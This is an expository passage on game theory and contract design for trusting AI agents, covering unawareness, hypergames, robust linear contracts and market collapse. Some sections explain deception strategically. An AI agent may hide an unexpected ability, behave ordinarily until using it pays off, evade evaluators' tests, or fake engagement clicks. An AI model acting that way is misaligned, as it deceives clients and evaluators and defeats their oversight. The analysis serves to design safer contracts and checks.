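To predict behaviour, the model needs payoffs for whatever follows the virtual move, and Halpern and Rêgo let the player estimate them. They compare this to a chess program that looks some moves ahead and then scores the position instead of following every line to the end. But unlike a chess program, which has the position it is scoring, the supplier has to score a situation it cannot describe. Schipper also uses imaginary actions, but he assumes their payoffs and acknowledges that he has no theory of how players should value them.

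In the custom-order example, this guess can determine the decision. Suppose the supplier adds a row for "custom order, then something goes wrong", which it thinks has probability *r* and would leave it with a payoff of *z*. If it otherwise expects a paid custom order, making the goods in advance is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *rz*, which is at least 2 only if *r* ≤ 1/(3 − *z*).

| Supplier's guess at its payoff if something goes wrong | Highest probability at which it should still start early |
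|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 33% |
| −2 | 20% |
| −7 | 10% |
| −97 | 1% |

The supplier now has to guess two numbers from little experience, and it could justify almost any decision by adjusting *z*. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a supplier can make trust more reasonable by limiting how much it could lose, for example by making a smaller batch, even if it doesn't know what it is protecting itself against.

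An unknown option may also be a good one. Schipper discusses a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. Player B can stop and secure 4 for each of them, or continue. One way of continuing seems certain to give each of them 3, so B stops. But continuing that way would have revealed an action of player A's that B has never thought of. If B suspects that such an action exists and values it highly enough, B continues that way and discovers it. If B values it too low, B stops and never finds out whether the estimate was right.

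### Hypergames

An older, related model is the hypergame, which Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, trace to work by Bennett in 1977. Each player in a hypergame analyses its own version of the game, which may differ from the others' versions. In a zeroth-level hypergame, every player analyses the true game. In a first-level hypergame, at least one player analyses the wrong game and nobody has noticed. In a second-level hypergame, a player knows about another's mistake and can take it into account.

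In the custom-order example, whether the supplier's unawareness harms it depends on the level of the hypergame. Suppose the supplier has never thought of reversal, but the agent assumes that it has. The agent expects the supplier to keep to stock, so it places a standard order. The supplier has made the goods in advance, and both get 2. This is a first-level hypergame. If the agent realises that the supplier is unaware, the hypergame becomes second-level, and the same mistake leaves the supplier with 0 while the agent gets 4.

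Hypergames need no common prior, and they let players be wrong about each other's goals and actions. Schipper's model allows fewer kinds of error, because players may overlook parts of the real game but may not imagine a different one. Kulkarni and Fu add that hypergames take less computation than Bayesian games. The analyst solves a few perceived games instead of working out the best responses to every belief the players could reach about each other's types.

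The main drawback is that most methods for solving hypergames assume that the players' misperceptions don't change during the game. This assumption is unlikely to hold for a supplier that has just lost a batch of goods to a reversed payment, because the supplier has now seen that payments can be reversed.

### When a player uses a private action

Kulkarni and Fu therefore built a hypergame in which a player's picture of the game changes during play. An attacker and a defender take turns moving the game from one position to another. The attacker tries to reach a goal and the defender tries to prevent this forever, which makes it a reachability game. At the start, the attacker knows that it has actions the defender doesn't know about. The defender sees every move and revises its picture of the game as soon as the attacker uses one of these actions.

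The defender also has a rule for inferring other abilities from an action it observes. In Kulkarni and Fu's illustration, a player believes that an opponent can climb one or two stairs at a time, then sees the opponent jump five. The player can infer that the opponent can also jump three or four.

Their smallest example has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and position 0 is the goal. From position 2, the defender can move to position 1 or position 3. From position 1, the attacker can reach the goal only by using its private action. From position 3, the attacker can only return to position 2. A defender that does not know about the private action thinks the attacker cannot reach the goal, so both of the defender's moves look safe.

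The attacker's best plan is to use its ordinary action at position 3 until the defender moves to position 1, and then use its private action to win. If it used the private action at position 3, the defender would learn of it and never move to position 1 again. If the defender chose between its two moves by tossing a coin, the chance that it would avoid position 1 ten times in a row would be only 1 in 1,024.

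Hiding the action helps the attacker only if the defender makes the mistake. Kulkarni and Fu prove that hiding the action never increases the number of positions from which the attacker can be certain to win in a finite number of moves. Any move that is safe against all of the attacker's actions also looks safe to a defender that knows only some of them, so the defender might choose only truly safe moves. But if the defender picks at random among all the moves that look safe, with some chance of each, it will eventually pick an unsafe one. The attacker can then win with probability one from some positions that would otherwise be lost.

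Kulkarni and Fu computed the size of this advantage for a game of capture the flag on a five-by-five grid. The attacker had to collect two flags and could jump over walls and cut through fences, neither of which the defender expected. Of the 6,388 possible game states, the attacker could win from 6,133 even against a defender that knew everything. If the defender was unaware and chose at random, the attacker could also win from 237 of the remaining 255, or 93%. When the attacker had to collect the flags in a fixed order without colliding with the defender, hiding its abilities let it win from 144 of the 156 states it would otherwise lose, or 92%.

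These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the defender chooses at random. If the defender habitually made the move that happened to be safe, the attacker would gain nothing. The model also sets no limit on how long the attacker may have to wait. But the reason for waiting doesn't depend on the exact percentages. An AI agent whose advantage is an option nobody expects may do best by behaving ordinarily until that option is decisive.

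Discovery also depends on what the surprised player infers from the evidence. In the capture-the-flag game, a defender that sees one jump infers that the attacker can jump in all four directions, but not that it can cut fences. A supplier that loses one payment may likewise conclude that the agent can reverse other payments without thinking of the agent's other powers.

The supplier may even misunderstand what it has seen. Foo and Schipper faced this problem when they extended Kuhn's theorem, a basic 1953 result about random choices. A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan before the game starts, or by making a separate random choice at each decision. Kuhn showed that separate choices can reproduce the effect of any random draw of plans exactly when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember what they knew and did earlier. It is not obvious that this result still holds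 when players are unaware of some actions, because a player cannot draw a plan that contains actions it has not thought of.

Foo and Schipper prove that perfect recall is still enough for the equivalence, as long as players do not invent past events to explain their present situation. The converse, that the equivalence implies perfect recall, holds only if each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play. The theorem lets analysts study random choices one decision at a time, and Schipper relies on it in his work on discovery. But the condition about invented events excludes cases that could easily happen. If the agent reverses a payment, the supplier might blame its bank and not discover that the agent can reverse payments.

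### Options that stay undiscovered

A supplier that understands what happened will play differently next time. It now considers the full table, keeps to stock and gets 2, so (4, 0) cannot be a stable result between the same two parties.

Schipper gives the example of a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has an action she has not thought of, which gives him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the action, and from then on she does the job herself. Existing theories, including Halpern and Rêgo's, predict the first round correctly, and it counts as an equilibrium under some of them. Schipper objects to calling it an equilibrium because the players' choices change the principal's understanding of the game, and those choices depended on her old understanding.

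He instead updates what each player is aware of after every round. He shows that this process always ends in a "self-confirming game", in which play leads to no further discoveries. It must end because the game has only finitely many versions and players never become less aware. But it can end before every player knows about every option.

In another of Schipper's examples, the principal also has an action that the agent has not thought of. She can use it only if he first makes a certain cooperative choice, and the result would then be best for both of them. Because he does not know this, his own hidden action always seems better for him than cooperating, so he takes it. She discovers his action, but if both choose rationally, he never reaches the point where he would see hers, however often they play. She would gladly tell him about it, but the game gives her no way to communicate.

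If he had once cooperated by mistake, she would have used her action and he would have discovered it. From then on he would have cooperated, and she would have remained unaware of his hidden action instead. So what each of them learns depends on what they happened to try. Schipper thinks some lasting unawareness of this kind is probably typical of real strategic situations.

The same can happen in the custom-order example. An unaware supplier that always keeps to stock receives only standard orders from either type of agent, so even a hundred such orders will not make it think of reversal.

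Schipper assumes players care only about the current round. An agent that plans ahead has a further reason not to use an option. Suppose an unaware supplier will take ten orders and makes the goods in advance until something goes wrong. If the agent reverses the first payment, it gets 4 from that order and 2 from each of the remaining nine, or 22. If it pays for nine orders and reverses the tenth payment, it gets 9 × 3 + 4 = 31. By then the supplier has been paid for nine custom orders, which seem to show the agent is safe.

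A counterparty therefore learns much more from seeing an action than from not seeing it. A single reversal proves that the agent could reverse payments at that time, although its owner may since have removed the power. As with the adversary on the road network, a long record without a reversal proves little if the agent had nothing to gain from one or was saving it for a better moment. Evaluators who test only the situations that seem worth testing face the same problem. In Schipper's delegation example, the agent could have discovered the missing option only by making a choice that looked like a mistake.

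## What can be guaranteed without probabilities?

A supplier that suspects an AI system has an unknown option can work out the least that each of the supplier's own strategies could earn. This avoids guessing how likely the option is or how much harm it would do. The supplier needs to know what is possible, but not how probable each possibility is.

### Two rules for choosing without a prior

Under the worst-case rule, also called maxmin, a player chooses the strategy whose lowest possible payoff is highest. In the custom-order example, a supplier follows this rule when it keeps to stock for a guaranteed payoff of 2. Minimax regret instead compares strategies by their regret, which is the gap between what a strategy earns and what the best available strategy would have earned. The player chooses the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

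The two rules can disagree. Suppose a client can offer an AI agent's owner either a quarter or a half of what a job earns. The client knows one proper way to do the work, which earns 100 on average and costs the owner 25. The agent may also have a shortcut that earns 40 and costs nothing. The owner will choose whichever method leaves them with more.

If the owner gets a quarter, proper work leaves it with 25 − 25 = 0 and the shortcut leaves it with 10, so the agent takes the shortcut if it has one. If the owner gets a half, proper work leaves it with 25 and the shortcut with 20, so the agent works properly in either case. (We assume that an owner who would gain nothing either way still has the work done.)

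| Owner's share | Client keeps, if there is no shortcut | Client keeps, if there is a shortcut | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Under the worst-case rule, the client offers a half, which always leaves it with 50. Under minimax regret, it offers a quarter, which is never more than 20 worse than a half, while a half can be 25 worse than a quarter. A client willing to use probabilities would offer a quarter if it thought the chance of a shortcut was below five ninths.

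The main reason to use the worst-case rule is that people can agree on its result even when they can't agree on a probability. Two clients with different estimates of the chance of a shortcut might make different offers, but both would accept that offering a half brings in at least 50. The drawback is that the rule depends only on each offer's lowest payoff. It would still favour offering a half even if offering a quarter earned the client ten times as much whenever there was no shortcut.

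Minimax regret takes such missed gains into account, but its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the client could also offer 42%. Proper work would then leave the owner slightly better off than the shortcut, and the client would keep 58 in both cases. The largest regret is now 28 for a quarter, 17 for 42% and 25 for a half. A half now ranks above a quarter, which reverses their earlier order, although the payoffs from those two offers have not changed.

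Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the worst-case approach to Soviet control theory. From 1969, a school founded by Vladimir Burkov studied how a governing body should plan and reward the work of subordinates whose abilities it does not know. The school described these abilities as a set of possibilities, without assigning probabilities to them, and judged each plan by its worst result over that set. Yuri Germeier, who worked on a related theory of hierarchical games, called the best of these worst-case results the "maximum guaranteed result".

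### A contract for an agent with unknown actions

The client in the example had thought of the shortcut, but Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, found a guarantee for a client that cannot list the agent's other actions. The client only has to know that its list may be incomplete.

In Carroll's model, a principal hires an agent to take an action that the principal cannot see. The agent does the work, bears its cost and receives the pay, so here it represents the AI agent and its owner together, and the principal represents the client. Each action has a nonnegative cost and a probability distribution over output. Output is measured in money, and the lowest possible output is 0.

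The client knows a set of actions *A*₀ that the agent has. The true set *A* may be any set that contains *A*₀, and the client assigns no probabilities to these sets. At least one known action must produce more than it costs. The game then has four steps:

1. The client offers a contract, which states a payment *w*(*y*) for every level of output *y*. No payment may be negative.
2. The agent, which knows *A*, chooses the action with the highest average payment minus cost. If several are equally good for it, it picks the one the client prefers.
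3. The action produces some output.
4. The client keeps the output minus the payment.

The client judges each contract by the lowest average amount it could keep, across all the sets *A* that contain *A*₀.

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the output. Suppose one known action has average output *E* and cost *c*. By taking it, the agent can be sure of α*E* − *c*. It will prefer an unknown action with output *E*′ and cost *c*′ only if α*E*′ − *c*′ is at least as much. Since *c*′ cannot be below zero, α*E*′ must be at least α*E* − *c*, which means

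*E*′ ≥ *E* − *c*/α.

The client keeps the remaining share, 1 − α, so it gets at least

(1 − α)(*E* − *c*/α),

provided this is positive. It cannot count on more, because the agent might have a costless action that produces just over *E* − *c*/α.

To find the best share, multiply out the guarantee to get *E* + *c* − α*E* − *c*/α. A higher share costs the client more in pay, α*E*, but reduces *c*/α, the output it could lose to an unknown action. The sum of these two terms is smallest when α² = *c*/*E*. The best share is therefore √(*c*/*E*), and the guarantee is

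*E* + *c* − 2√(*Ec*) = (√*E* − √*c*)².

For the job that earns 100 and costs 25, the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. The same share guaranteed 50 earlier, when the only shortcut earned 40. The guarantee is lower now because the agent might have a free shortcut that earns slightly more than 50, which the owner would prefer to proper work.

| Owner's share | Owner's profit from the known action | Lowest output the client could face | Client's guarantee | Client keeps, if the known action is the only productive one |
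|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 30% | 5 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 40% | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 75% | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |

A share of a quarter just covers the cost of the known action. It is the best offer if the agent has no other way to produce anything, but it guarantees nothing, because the owner would prefer any free action that produces some output. Offering a half raises the guarantee from 0 to 25 but gives up 25 in the good case.

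If the client knows several actions, it should base the share on the one with the largest √*E* − √*c*, which may not be the most profitable. Suppose the client learns that the agent can also do a simpler version of the job, which earns 64 and costs 4. The surplus is only 60, compared with 75 for the full job, but the guarantee rises to (8 − 2)² = 36 and the best share drops to a quarter. Low-cost work gives the client a better guarantee because the owner is willing to do it for a small share.

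### Why a fixed share protects the client

The client knows how much the agent can earn from the known action, but almost nothing else about what the agent will do. The agent won't choose an action that earns it less than that. Because a fixed share makes their payoffs rise and fall together, this minimum for the agent also guarantees a minimum for the client. In Carroll's example, the agent receives a third of the output and has a known action worth 400 to it. Whatever it does instead must pay it at least 400, so the client, which gets two thirds, receives at least 800.

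A bonus does not tie the owner's payoff to the client's in this way. Suppose the known action always earns exactly 100, and the client pays 50 if the job earns at least 60 and nothing otherwise. If the agent works properly, this costs the client the same as a half share. But the agent may also have a free method that earns 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The owner would then get just over 25 on average, more than the 25 left after the cost of proper work. The client would get only about 5.

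Carroll's proof that no other single contract guarantees more than the best linear one can be drawn as a graph, with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis:

1. Draw the contract as a curve. Any action the agent takes has an average output and an average payment, which together give a point on the curve or in the area enclosed by joining up its points with straight lines.
2. Draw a horizontal line at the amount the agent can earn from the known actions. The agent will only choose points on or above this line. The worst of them for the client is where the line meets the left edge of the area, because there the client pays that amount for the least output.
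3. Draw a straight line that touches the area at this worst point and has the whole area on or below it. Treat this line as a new contract. It pays at least as much as the old one at every output, so the agent's minimum is no lower. Along the line, the client's payoff rises with the agent's, so the client's minimum is no lower either.
4. If the line starts above zero, it includes a fixed payment that the agent gets whatever it does. Removing this payment does not change the agent's choice and saves the client money. What remains is a fixed share.

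Under the bonus contract, the worst case for the client is an output of 30 and a payment of 25, which leaves the client with 5. A contract that always pays the same share of output as at that point, five sixths, raises the client's guarantee to 11.7. Lowering the share to one half raises the guarantee to 25.

The client can do better still by choosing the share at random, as Kambhampati showed in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (2022). Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the best way to do this in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. The client still offers only linear contracts, and its average guarantee is the highest value of (α*E* − *c*)/(−ln(1 − α)). For our job this is about 38, which the client achieves by drawing a share between 0 and 62%. Randomizing helps even though the agent sees the share before it acts, because no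 single shortcut is the worst possible one for every share the client might draw.

Kambhampati and colleagues explain that randomising provides this extra protection if the agent's action set is settled before the draw, but has no value if the set can depend on the result. If the owner could connect a new tool after seeing the offer, the client would therefore be guaranteed only 25.

Carroll shows that the client could guarantee itself more if it knew the agent's action set before making its offer. However, offering a menu of contracts to learn about the agent's abilities from its choice does not raise the guarantee above that of the best single contract, because the agent chooses in its own interest.

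### Do the assumptions fit an AI agent?

Software doesn't need wages, so it is not obvious what "payment" and "cost" would mean for an AI agent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a brand's marketing campaign. AI companies usually charge by subscription or by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The paper suggests paying according to profit or audience engagement instead. Charging by the token doesn't give the client the kind of guarantee Carroll describes, because the agent's owner earns more when the agent writes more, even if the campaign fails.

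In the simplest interpretation, the payment goes to the owner, and the cost is what the owner spends on computing and human checks. The owner decides whether to run an expensive model or a cheap one, and the client sees only the result. This fits Carroll's model well as long as the AI agent acts in the owner's financial interest. Alternatively, the payment could be a score that the system has been trained or instructed to pursue, with a deduction for the computing time it uses. A developer can set such a score at no expense, but the guarantee then holds only if the system actually pursues the score.

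Carroll also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that is, they care only about averages. This is reasonable for an owner whose agent does thousands of small jobs. It is less reasonable for a client with one job that must not fail, because a guaranteed average of 25 can still mean an even chance of 50 or nothing.

Most of the client's loss comes from the rule against negative payments. If the owner could pay the client 75 in advance and keep all the output, it would break even by using the known action, and the client would have 75 for certain. An AI agent has no money of its own to risk, but its owner may. If the owner paid a fee of 10 for the job and still received half the output, the client's guarantee would rise from 25 to 35.

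The guarantee also depends on the agent still having the known action, which an earlier successful trial does not ensure. Carroll extends the theorem to clients that are unsure which of several sets of actions the agent is certain to have. For example, if the job might cost the owner either 25 or 36, the client should plan for 36, so it offers 60% and is guaranteed 16. If the known action might have disappeared with nothing productive in its place, no contract guarantees the client anything.

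Theft is a more serious problem, because an action that benefits the agent directly has a negative cost. The theorem still holds if the client knows a limit on this benefit and adds that limit to the cost of the known action. If the agent could gain up to 11 from misusing the client's data, the guarantee for our job would fall from 25 to (10 − 6)² = 16. Once the possible gain reaches 75, no contract guarantees the client anything. Carroll says the model does not suit an agent that might be able to steal all the output. A share of the profits therefore can't protect a client that gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its bank account.

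The agent in Carroll's model always finds its best action, while a real AI agent may misread the contract or miscalculate. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study an agent that may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below its best. They measure rewards and costs on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the agent picks whichever of these actions is worst for the client. With the best contract for this situation, the client gets at most 2√δ − δ less than it would from an agent that makes no mistakes. This limit is 0.19 when δ = 0.01, and they prove that losses close to the limit can occur, so very small mistakes by the agent can cause large losses for the client.

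Their client knows all the agent's actions and loses money because its contract relies on this knowledge. Carroll's guarantee is less sensitive to mistakes. If the agent may fall short of its best payoff by *d*, the guarantee falls as much as it would if the known action cost *d* more. With a half share, an error that costs the owner 1 reduces the client's guarantee only from 25 to 24.

Finally, the client must be able to measure output correctly. If payment depends on audience engagement and the agent can generate fake clicks, the contract guarantees only a minimum number of clicks. The client would need to base payment on something the agent cannot falsify, such as money received from customers.

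### When a different fact is unknown

A fixed share is not usually the best contract when the client knows everything except which action the agent takes. In an example from Dütting and colleagues with three actions and three outcomes, the best fixed share earns the client 3, while paying only for the best outcome earns it 3.5. The argument for a fixed share depends on the client lacking other information as well, and the right share depends on which information it lacks.

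Carroll's client doesn't know all of the agent's possible actions, but it knows how output varies under each action it's aware of. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the client knows what the agent can do, what each level of effort costs and the average result it produces, but not how results vary around that average. A company might be in this position if it had seen an AI agent's average test scores but not how often the agent fails badly.

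Linear contracts again give the best guarantee, for a different reason. The average payment under a fixed share depends only on average output, so the unknown variation affects neither the agent's choice nor the client's payoff, whereas under any other contract it might affect both. The proof is short when there is only one measure of output. For any contract, we can draw a straight line from its payment for zero output to its payment for the highest possible output. If output always falls at one of these two extremes, the original contract pays the same on average as the line. The line's performance does not depend on the variation, so its guarantee is at least as good as the original contract's. Zuo extends the result to agents that perform several tasks at once, where the possible outputs have no simple pair of extremes.

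The two kinds of ignorance lead to different offers for the same job. If the client knows that the agent can only do the job properly or do nothing, but does not know how the earnings vary around 100, it should offer a quarter of the earnings and is guaranteed 75. If it knows how the earnings vary but not what else the agent can do, it should offer half and is guaranteed 25. A client that mistakes the second situation for the first will offer a quarter, which guarantees it nothing. Carroll similarly warns economists that his theorem does not justify assuming that all the agent's actions are known and then choosing the best linear contract.

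A client that knows none of these facts can still learn from experience if it hires often enough. The usual aim is to limit regret, the total shortfall from the best single contract in hindsight. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu and co-authors for a client that meets an agent in each round, with the agent's type always drawn from the same unknown distribution. If the client uses only linear contracts, its total regret over *S* rounds need grow no faster than about *S* to the power 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret per round is about 10% of the maximum reward after a thousand rounds and 1% after a million.

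If the client searches among all possible contracts and there are ten possible outcomes, no method can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than *S* to the power 11/12. This corresponds to an average regret of about 32% per job after a million jobs. The comparison favours linear contracts partly because the client measures their regret only against the best linear contract, which may be worse than the best contract overall. The result also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, which may not hold over a million jobs if owners keep upgrading their models.

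### Is the worst case too unlikely to matter?

The worst case for a client that offers a half is an agent with a free method that earns just over 50. There is no particular reason to expect such a method to exist, and preparing for it is expensive. Suppose the client thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has a free but almost worthless shortcut, and that otherwise the agent has only the known action. Offering a quarter would earn the client about 71 on average, compared with 50 for a half. A client who trusts the 5% estimate would therefore expect to lose about 21 by following the worst-case rule.

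Carroll accepts that it is unrealistic for the agent to produce large amounts of output for free, so he lets the client set a minimum cost for each level of output. He shows that a linear contract is still optimal. For example, if every method costs at least a tenth of what it earns, the best share for our job is about 47% and the guarantee rises from 25 to 31.5. Ruling out some of the least plausible cases improves the guarantee without requiring probabilities.

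Carroll also replies that the theorem gives the same answer if the client considers only the known actions plus at most one more, so the agent does not need a huge set of hidden abilities. This makes the assumption more plausible for an AI agent, which might well have one tool that the client doesn't know about. But the extra action could still be almost anything, and Carroll notes that the result can fail if the client considers only actions similar to the known ones. This reply therefore doesn't show that the worst action is at all likely.

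Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) combine the worst-case rule with probabilities. They study a buyer that has a best guess about a seller's costs and the value of the goods but does not fully trust that guess. The buyer first finds all the purchasing rules with the highest worst-case payoff, then uses its best guess to choose among them, so using the guess does not lower its guaranteed payoff.

This helps only if several options tie for the best guarantee. In Carroll's model, if the client knows a single action and that action could produce any possible level of output, only one contract has the highest guarantee, so the client can't use its best guess to choose between contracts. To have a choice, the client would have to accept a slightly lower guarantee. For our job, a share of 36.5% guarantees 20 instead of 25, but leaves the client with 63.5 instead of 50 if the known action is the only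 productive one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the client thinks a shortcut is. A rough estimate may be enough, because the client is still guaranteed 20 on average even if the estimate is completely wrong.

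## How do trusting and worst-case assumptions change the outcome?

Any rule a supplier uses to handle its uncertainty about a purchasing agent leads it either to make the custom goods in advance or to keep to stock. The table shows the outcomes of five such rules in the custom-order example, with the agent's payoff first in each pair. We assume that the agent correctly anticipates what the supplier will do, and that an agent without the power to reverse payments orders custom goods whenever it expects them to be ready.

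| Supplier's rule | What the supplier does | Payoffs if the agent cannot reverse payments | Payoffs if the agent can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by default | Makes the goods | (3, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Highest average payoff, with a 10% chance that the agent can reverse | Makes the goods | (3, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Highest average payoff, with a 50% chance that the agent can reverse | Keeps to stock | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
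| Worst-case rule | Keeps to stock | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Minimax regret | Keeps to stock | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Suppose the supplier makes the goods and the agent reverses the payment. The supplier gets 0 when it could have had 2 by keeping to stock, so its regret is 2. If it keeps to stock when the agent would have paid, it gets 2 instead of 3, so its regret is 1. Minimax regret therefore favours keeping to stock.

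This compares only the two definite strategies. A supplier that started early one time in three could reduce its largest average regret to two thirds, provided that agents still ordered custom goods. But an agent that cannot reverse payments orders custom goods only if the chance of finding them ready is at least one half, so it would order standard goods if it knew the supplier's odds.

A decision rule that doesn't use probabilities can still lead to the same choice as assuming one. Trusting by default amounts to setting *p*, the probability that the agent can reverse payments, to 0. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice as setting *p* to 1, and minimax regret leads to the same choice as setting it to one half. This is because, with two actions and two types of agent, comparing the largest regrets is equivalent to comparing average payoffs at even odds. A supplier may choose minimax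 regret because it has no idea how many agents can reverse payments, but it then acts as if it expects half of all agents to cheat.

The supplier's threshold of one third is one case of a general formula. Let *gain* be the payoff from trusting an agent that turns out to be harmless, *loss* the payoff from trusting one that does not, and *safe* the payoff from not trusting at all, which lies between the other two. Trusting pays as long as

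*p* ≤ (gain − safe)/(gain − loss).

For the supplier, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. The numerator is the loss from undue caution, and the denominator is that loss plus the loss from misplaced trust.

The same agent can deserve trust for one job and not for another. Suppose a client values a job at 10 if an AI agent does it properly and at 9 if its own staff do it. If the agent might delete customer records, which the client values at −90, the client should delegate only if the chance of deletion is at most 1%. If the worst the agent could do is waste an afternoon, which would reduce the job's value to 7, the client can delegate as long as the chance of that is at most one third.

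### Who pays for each mistake?

Undue caution leaves the supplier and the owner of the restricted agent with 2 each instead of 3. With misplaced trust, the supplier loses 2 and the agent's owner gains 2. If the payoffs are amounts of money that we can add together, undue caution reduces the total by 2, while misplaced trust transfers 2 from the supplier to the agent's owner.

The supplier has no reason to count the owner's loss. Suppose 40 of every 100 agents can reverse payments. A supplier earns 180 from 100 orders if it makes the goods in advance and 200 if it keeps to stock. Keeping to stock therefore earns the supplier 20 more, but the owners of the 60 restricted agents, which cannot reverse payments, lose 60 in total. If only 10 agents in 100 can reverse payments, the worst-case rule hurts the supplier too. It earns 200 instead of 270, and the owners of the 90 restricted agents lose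 90 in total.

Suppliers are also more likely to notice and correct too much trust than too much caution. A reversed payment shows up as a loss in their accounts, but a supplier that always keeps to stock never learns which agents would have paid.

### What if owners choose permissions that suppliers cannot see?

These calculations treat *p* as a fixed fact about the agents in use. But owners set the permissions, and they may do so with the suppliers' behaviour in mind. Suppose each owner privately decides whether its agent can reverse payments. (What follows is an illustration built on the custom-order example, not a published result.)

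If the power is free, an owner has no reason to refuse it, because it raises the owner's payoff from 3 to 4 when the supplier makes the goods in advance and makes no difference when the supplier sells from stock. So once suppliers trust, every owner wants the power, *p* rises to 1, and suppliers go back to selling from stock. A supplier that assumed the worst at the start may have been wrong about the agents then in use, but its assumption would come true if suppliers began to trust. An owner that means to pay cannot prevent this by quietly restricting its own agent, because suppliers respond only to restrictions they can see.

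Now suppose that the power costs the owner *k*, perhaps because payment services charge more for reversible payments. If the supplier makes the goods in advance with probability *q*, a custom order is worth 1 + 2*q* to an owner without the power and 1 + 3*q* − *k* to an owner with it. Owners are indifferent between the two when

1 + 3*q* − *k* = 1 + 2*q*, which means *q* = *k*.

The supplier is indifferent between its two choices when *p* is one third. If *k* is between one half and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a third of owners hold the power and suppliers make the goods in advance with probability *k*. The lower limit on *k* is one half because agents without the power order custom only if *q* is at least one half.

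| Cost of holding the power | Share of owners that hold it | Probability that the supplier starts early | Orders that end in a reversal | Owner's average payoff | Supplier's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 50% | 17% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 70% | 23% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 90% | 30% | 2.8 | 2 |
| More than 1 | None | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 3 |

Within this range, making the power more expensive makes suppliers more trusting but does not reduce the share of owners that hold it. Reversals become more common because suppliers risk them more often. Suppliers earn no more than they would from stock. Once the cost exceeds 1, the power costs more than it can ever bring in, so no owner takes it and suppliers can trust everyone.

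If the power costs more than zero but less than one half, the custom trade disappears even though no owner buys the power. Agents without the power would order custom goods only if suppliers started early at least half the time. But if suppliers did so, every owner would buy the power, and suppliers would then stop starting early. Whatever the power costs, the equilibrium with only standard orders remains possible.

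### Why the harmless agents leave

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described a similar collapse in the used-car trade. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" but the buyer does not, so both kinds sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

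In Akerlof's worked example, nobody sells a car. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car with quality above 0. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality of 1 or less. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the average quality falls with it. At any price up to 2, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of the price to buyers, and above 2 they are worth an even smaller share.

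Harmless agents, which cannot reverse payments, are like the good cars. When some of them order standard goods to be safe, dangerous agents make up a larger share of custom orders. If that share passes one third, the supplier stops making custom goods in advance, and the remaining harmless agents lose that trade too.

The sellers in the worked example cannot change the quality of their cars, whereas an agent's owner chooses its permissions. Akerlof's broader argument also applies when sellers choose quality. When buyers judge by an average, a seller that offers good quality raises the average for everyone but keeps little of the benefit. Similarly, an owner that gives up the power to reverse payments slightly lowers *p* for the whole market but forgoes a gain of 1 on every order from a trusting supplier.

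Akerlof argues that dishonesty does harm by driving out honest business as well as by cheating buyers. In the custom-order example, the lost business may be the only harm. If no supplier trusts any agent, no agent has a reason to reverse a payment. An industry could therefore report no reversals and still lose every custom order that would have benefited both sides.

### When precautions provoke the danger

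In the custom-order example, owners want the power to reverse payments because suppliers trust them. Distrust can also lead people to acquire dangerous powers. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analyses how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. The others may then arm as well, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. This can happen even if every state would prefer that they all disarm.

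Jervis begins with the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag. A hunter who doubts the others may chase a rabbit instead. The custom-order example has much the same structure when the agent cannot reverse payments, and the standard order corresponds to the rabbit.

Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. It concluded that Britain should build, because doing so would leave Britain no worse off than before apart from the expense, while a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off. The memo left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

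A similar spiral could develop between suppliers and owners. Suppliers that fear reversals might demand payment before they ship. Owners would then risk paying for goods that never arrive, so even honest owners would want their agents to be able to reverse payments. As more agents gained that ability, suppliers would have more reason to be cautious and might tighten their terms further. The custom-order example doesn't cover this case, because its supplier always delivers and an owner would reverse a payment only to cheat.

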